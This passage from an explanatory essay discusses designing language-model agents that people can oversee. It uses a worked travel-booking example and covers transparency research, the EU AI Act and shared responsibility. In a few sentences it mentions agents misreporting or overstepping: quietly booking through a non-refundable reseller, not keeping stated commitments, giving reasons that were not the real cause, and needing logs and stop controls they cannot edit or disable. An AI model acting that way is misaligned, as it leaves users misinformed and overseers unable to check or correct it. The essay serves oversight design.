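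Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot from a distance. One task was to pick up a hose. The team tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. This kept failing because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay. Pausing before each step let the operator anticipate problems, but the operator still had to start again after any failure. The team then let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the competition, the operator ran about 50 of these scripted sequences over five attempts at the hose task. Half needed no intervention, and the operator recovered from all eight that failed.

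A control that people rarely use can still be essential. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm into place, and the rest by moving individual joints. Without the second method, the team would have failed three of the five attempts.

The team came first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This result is only weak evidence for the method, because the teams differed in many other ways and the winners had also put a lot of work into making the robot walk reliably. The history of the hose script is stronger evidence because the robot and the task stayed the same while the design changed.

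### A trip worked through

Suppose Maya asks a language-model agent to arrange and pay for a two-day work trip to Lyon that costs at most €900. The colours below are examples, and a designer should choose the actual ones based on tests.

| Step | Agent performs | Maya supports | Maya performs | Agent supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle what the trip requires | Orange: doesn't know she wants to arrive the night before | Orange | Green | Yellow: spots clashes in her calendar |
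| Find transport and hotels | Green | Green: can name a preferred airline | Yellow: will miss some options | Yellow |
| Choose an itinerary | Yellow: may misjudge what she would give up | Yellow | Green | Green: ranks the options |
| Pay | Orange: her bank wants her to confirm | Orange | Green | Green: fills in the forms |
| Rebook after a cancellation | Yellow | Yellow | Orange: may be in the air | Orange |

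If the designer wants the agent to lead and Maya to support it, each row leads to requirements.

| Step | What the agent must show | What it must predict about Maya | Where it must accept redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle what the trip requires | Its reading of the request, including its assumptions | Which gaps she would want to fill herself | Any requirement, even later in the run |
| Find transport and hotels | Which sites it searched and which it could not open | What would rule an option out for her | New limits, without restarting the search |
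| Choose an itinerary | A few options, each with its full price and main drawback | Whether she would pay €40 to avoid a 6 a.m. flight | Another option, or a change to one part |
| Pay | Payee, amount, dates and refund terms | When she can confirm, and so whether the fare will last | A refusal, or her decision to pay herself |
| Rebook after a cancellation | What has changed, what it has reserved and any deadline | Whether she is reachable, and what she would accept | Her taking over or reversing the new booking |

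Maya has to be able to predict the agent too. She needs to know that it will never pay without asking, and that a long silence means it is still searching rather than stuck. She also has to be open to redirection, for instance when the agent warns her that the fare will probably be gone by evening.

The last stage of the method is to reassess the whole table after every design change. Suppose the developer gives the agent a stored card that needs no confirmation. Payment turns from orange to green, and Maya saves a minute. But if the confirmation screen was the only place where she saw the dates, an agent that has misread "next Friday" will now buy a ticket for the wrong day. Like the replayed grasp, the automated payment removes a person's chance to check the work, and nobody had listed Maya's check as a step. The developer could restore the check by showing the dates when Maya chooses an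 itinerary, or by having the agent book only fares she can cancel within a day.

In *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, IJtsma and Hargis (2026) object that Coactive Design does not model the work of coordinating and scales poorly to many people and machines. A table for two partners who can each perform or support needs four columns, as Maya's does, but a table for five would need 25. IJtsma and Hargis propose a network model that designers can simulate to see how the demands of coordination change over time. A designer could not tell from Maya's table that she might hear nothing for an hour and then face a cancelled flight, an expiring fare and a request from her bank within ten minutes.

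A more serious weakness with language-model agents is that the designer has to know what the agent can do. The biologists with the fruit-fly videos might well have marked "average the flies' speeds" green, and they would have seen nothing in the table to make them ask how many flies were behind each average. A robot that can lift 50 pounds today can probably do so tomorrow, but a language model's reliability can depend on the wording of the request and change with the next version. It seems safer to mark any untested step yellow and to redo the table whenever the model changes.

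### Agreements, negotiation and early warnings

Johnson and colleagues connect their requirements to Gary Klein and colleagues' 2004 list of ten challenges for making automation a "team player". Several of the ten restate observability, predictability or directability. The most useful additions concern what the partners commit to.

The first challenge is to honour a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. If a hotel's website blocks Maya's agent, the compact requires the agent to tell her that it cannot finish that step. Quietly booking the room through a reseller that gives no refunds would break the compact, even though she would get her room.

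Partners must also be able to negotiate goals. Suppose arriving the night before would bring the trip to €960, which is over Maya's budget. An agent that treats its goals as fixed would have to drop one of her requirements or report failure, while one that can negotiate would tell her about the conflict and ask whether she would rather raise the budget or travel in the morning.

Another challenge is to direct a partner's attention before something fails. An autopilot can compensate for ice on a wing without the crew noticing, until it nears the limit of what it can do and they have to take over in a hurry. Similarly, an agent that has spent €870 of the €900 and still has to book the airport transfer should mention it before the money runs out. The list also includes keeping the effort of coordinating low, as people do when they establish common ground in conversation.

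In 2004 no machine could enter fully into such an agreement. Language-model agents can at least discuss goals in ordinary language, but Zhou and colleagues found that coding agents state commitments more easily than they keep them.

### Current state, reasons and projected outcome

Designers of an observable agent must decide what it should show. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, in which an agent should convey three levels of information: its current state, goals and plans; its reasons and constraints; and the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are. Before buying a ticket, Maya's agent might tell her that it has picked the 7.40 train, that the next one arrives after registration closes, and that the connection is so tight that she could miss it.

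*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews experiments from three military research programmes. In one, people monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Adding projected outcomes to a display that already gave the robot's reasons helped people understand those reasons and predict the robot's future state, without increasing the workload they reported. The effects were modest, with the choice of display explaining about 6 per cent of the variation. Adding markers of uncertainty gave no further benefit.

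In another programme, an agent recommended plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. People were best at accepting its good recommendations and rejecting its bad ones when they had all three levels of information. The added information did not slow them down in the first study, but it did in a similar second study.

The third programme suggests that giving people more detail does not always help and can do harm. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy. When it gave a short reason, such as dense fog ahead, people became less inclined to accept its advice uncritically. When it also said when it had received the information, that benefit disappeared, perhaps because people did not know how to interpret the time. In a second experiment, where people already had information about both routes, the reasons helped little and seemed to hurt the performance of people who had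 rated themselves as prone to complacency.

A travel agent program that reports "price checked six hours ago" could cause the same difficulty, since few users know whether six hours is a long time for an air fare. Users would also understand what the six hours mean if the program said, "The price may have changed, so I will check it again before paying."

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on automatic collision avoidance for ships, also found that transparency affected people's performance and their awareness of the situation, but not their mental workload. In *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) point out that each decision in the military experiments stood alone, whereas in real work one decision shapes the next, as Maya's choice of train narrows her choice of hotel. Designers of language-model agents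 also face the problem that the reason an agent gives may not be the one that produced its choice.

### What standards and rules ask for

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, based on an expert meeting in May 2026 and existing practice in companies and governments. One principle is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent did. Another is legibility, which here means that people can understand its planning, tool choices and intermediate reasoning. Magentic-One's 7,230-word log about presidents' birthplaces was auditable but hardly legible, while a clear summary with no log behind it could not be audited.

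Casper and Mindermann describe one proposed standard for a sufficient explanation, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It combines a summary of the plan, a trace of each tool's inputs and outputs, and indicators of whether the agent complied with policy. It covers every stage of a run. For Maya's payment, a packet might contain the plan to book a train and a hotel, the €870 charge, and an indicator that the total was within budget.

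That would help an auditor, but the packet as described has no place for assumptions, so everything in it could be correct even if the agent had assumed the wrong week. The compliance marks must also come from somewhere other than the agent, or they could mislead readers, as the green ticks in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues may have done.

The European Union's AI Act makes similar demands of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for people to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stop it and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation of the decision's main elements. The affected person is often not the user. If a company uses an agent to screen job applicants, for example, an explanation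 written for the recruiter may be of little use to a rejected applicant.

Under the Act's original schedule, Articles 13 and 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as December 2027. An agent that only books work trips is unlikely to count as high-risk in any case, so Maya would depend mainly on what its developer and her employer chose to provide.

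Developers also write rules for the model itself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to give heavy weight to keeping its work legible to people, and notes that it may need to take active steps so that people can oversee fast work. OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and to control and communicate side effects. Rules like these can cover situations that no designer listed, such as an unexpected fee halfway through a booking. But a model may fail to follow them, so they cannot replace a log the agent can't edit or a stop control it can't disable. Casper and Mindermann therefore want developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning.

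### Who carries the duty

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh object that such assurances give users responsibility without the ability to carry it out. Users who can intervene but lack the other three components of oversight (knowledge, observation and control) risk becoming what researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones". They absorb the blame for failures that other people shaped, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

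Suppose Maya's employer gives the travel agent program to 200 staff, and one of them approves a non-refundable booking for the wrong week. Before blaming that person, the employer can use the four components to decide what to ask. Had anyone told the staff that the agent sometimes misreads dates? Did the approval screen show the dates? Could the employee have ruled out non-refundable fares beforehand? Was there time to cancel? If every answer is yes, the employee bears a good part of the responsibility. If the screen showed only a price and a button, the employee could have rejected the booking but had no way of knowing that the dates were wrong.

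Passi and Singh divide responsibility between builders, who make the agent, and deployers, the organisations that use it. They want builders to let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and to explain what each setting does. Deployers should give reviewers time, training and the authority to halt a run or contest a result. They should also secure access to the relevant logs before adopting an agent, so they don't depend on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong.

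Casper and Mindermann split the work in much the same way but add whoever controls the agent's environment. That party must be able to reverse the agent's effects when necessary, because stopping the agent does not cancel a booking it has already made. Their scheme also leaves some duties shared, which creates the risk that each party will assume another has taken care of them.

All these safeguards add friction, which makes an agent less useful. Passi and Singh consider reviews, approvals and records necessary, but concede that an agent loses much of its practical value if users have to review every action. Suppose Maya would need an hour to book the trip herself. Briefing the agent takes her 5 minutes, and each approval takes another 5, including the time to get back to her other work. Eleven approvals would use up all the time she saved. With two, she would still save 45 minutes.

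The interdependence table can help decide where those two should go. She adds little to the search, so asking for her approval there would mostly waste her time. She can improve the choice of itinerary, and a wrong payment may be hard to reverse. The table identifies the steps where her answer could make a difference, but a separate calculation is needed to decide how serious and how hard to reverse a mistake must be before the agent asks.

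People may still disagree about how much friction is worthwhile, because not all of them bear the consequences of mistakes. Passi and Singh note that the market often rewards builders for seamless completion rather than for work that people can inspect. Maya may also prefer fewer interruptions if her employer pays for the tickets. The employer therefore has reason to insist on an approval step that neither Maya nor the vendor would have chosen.
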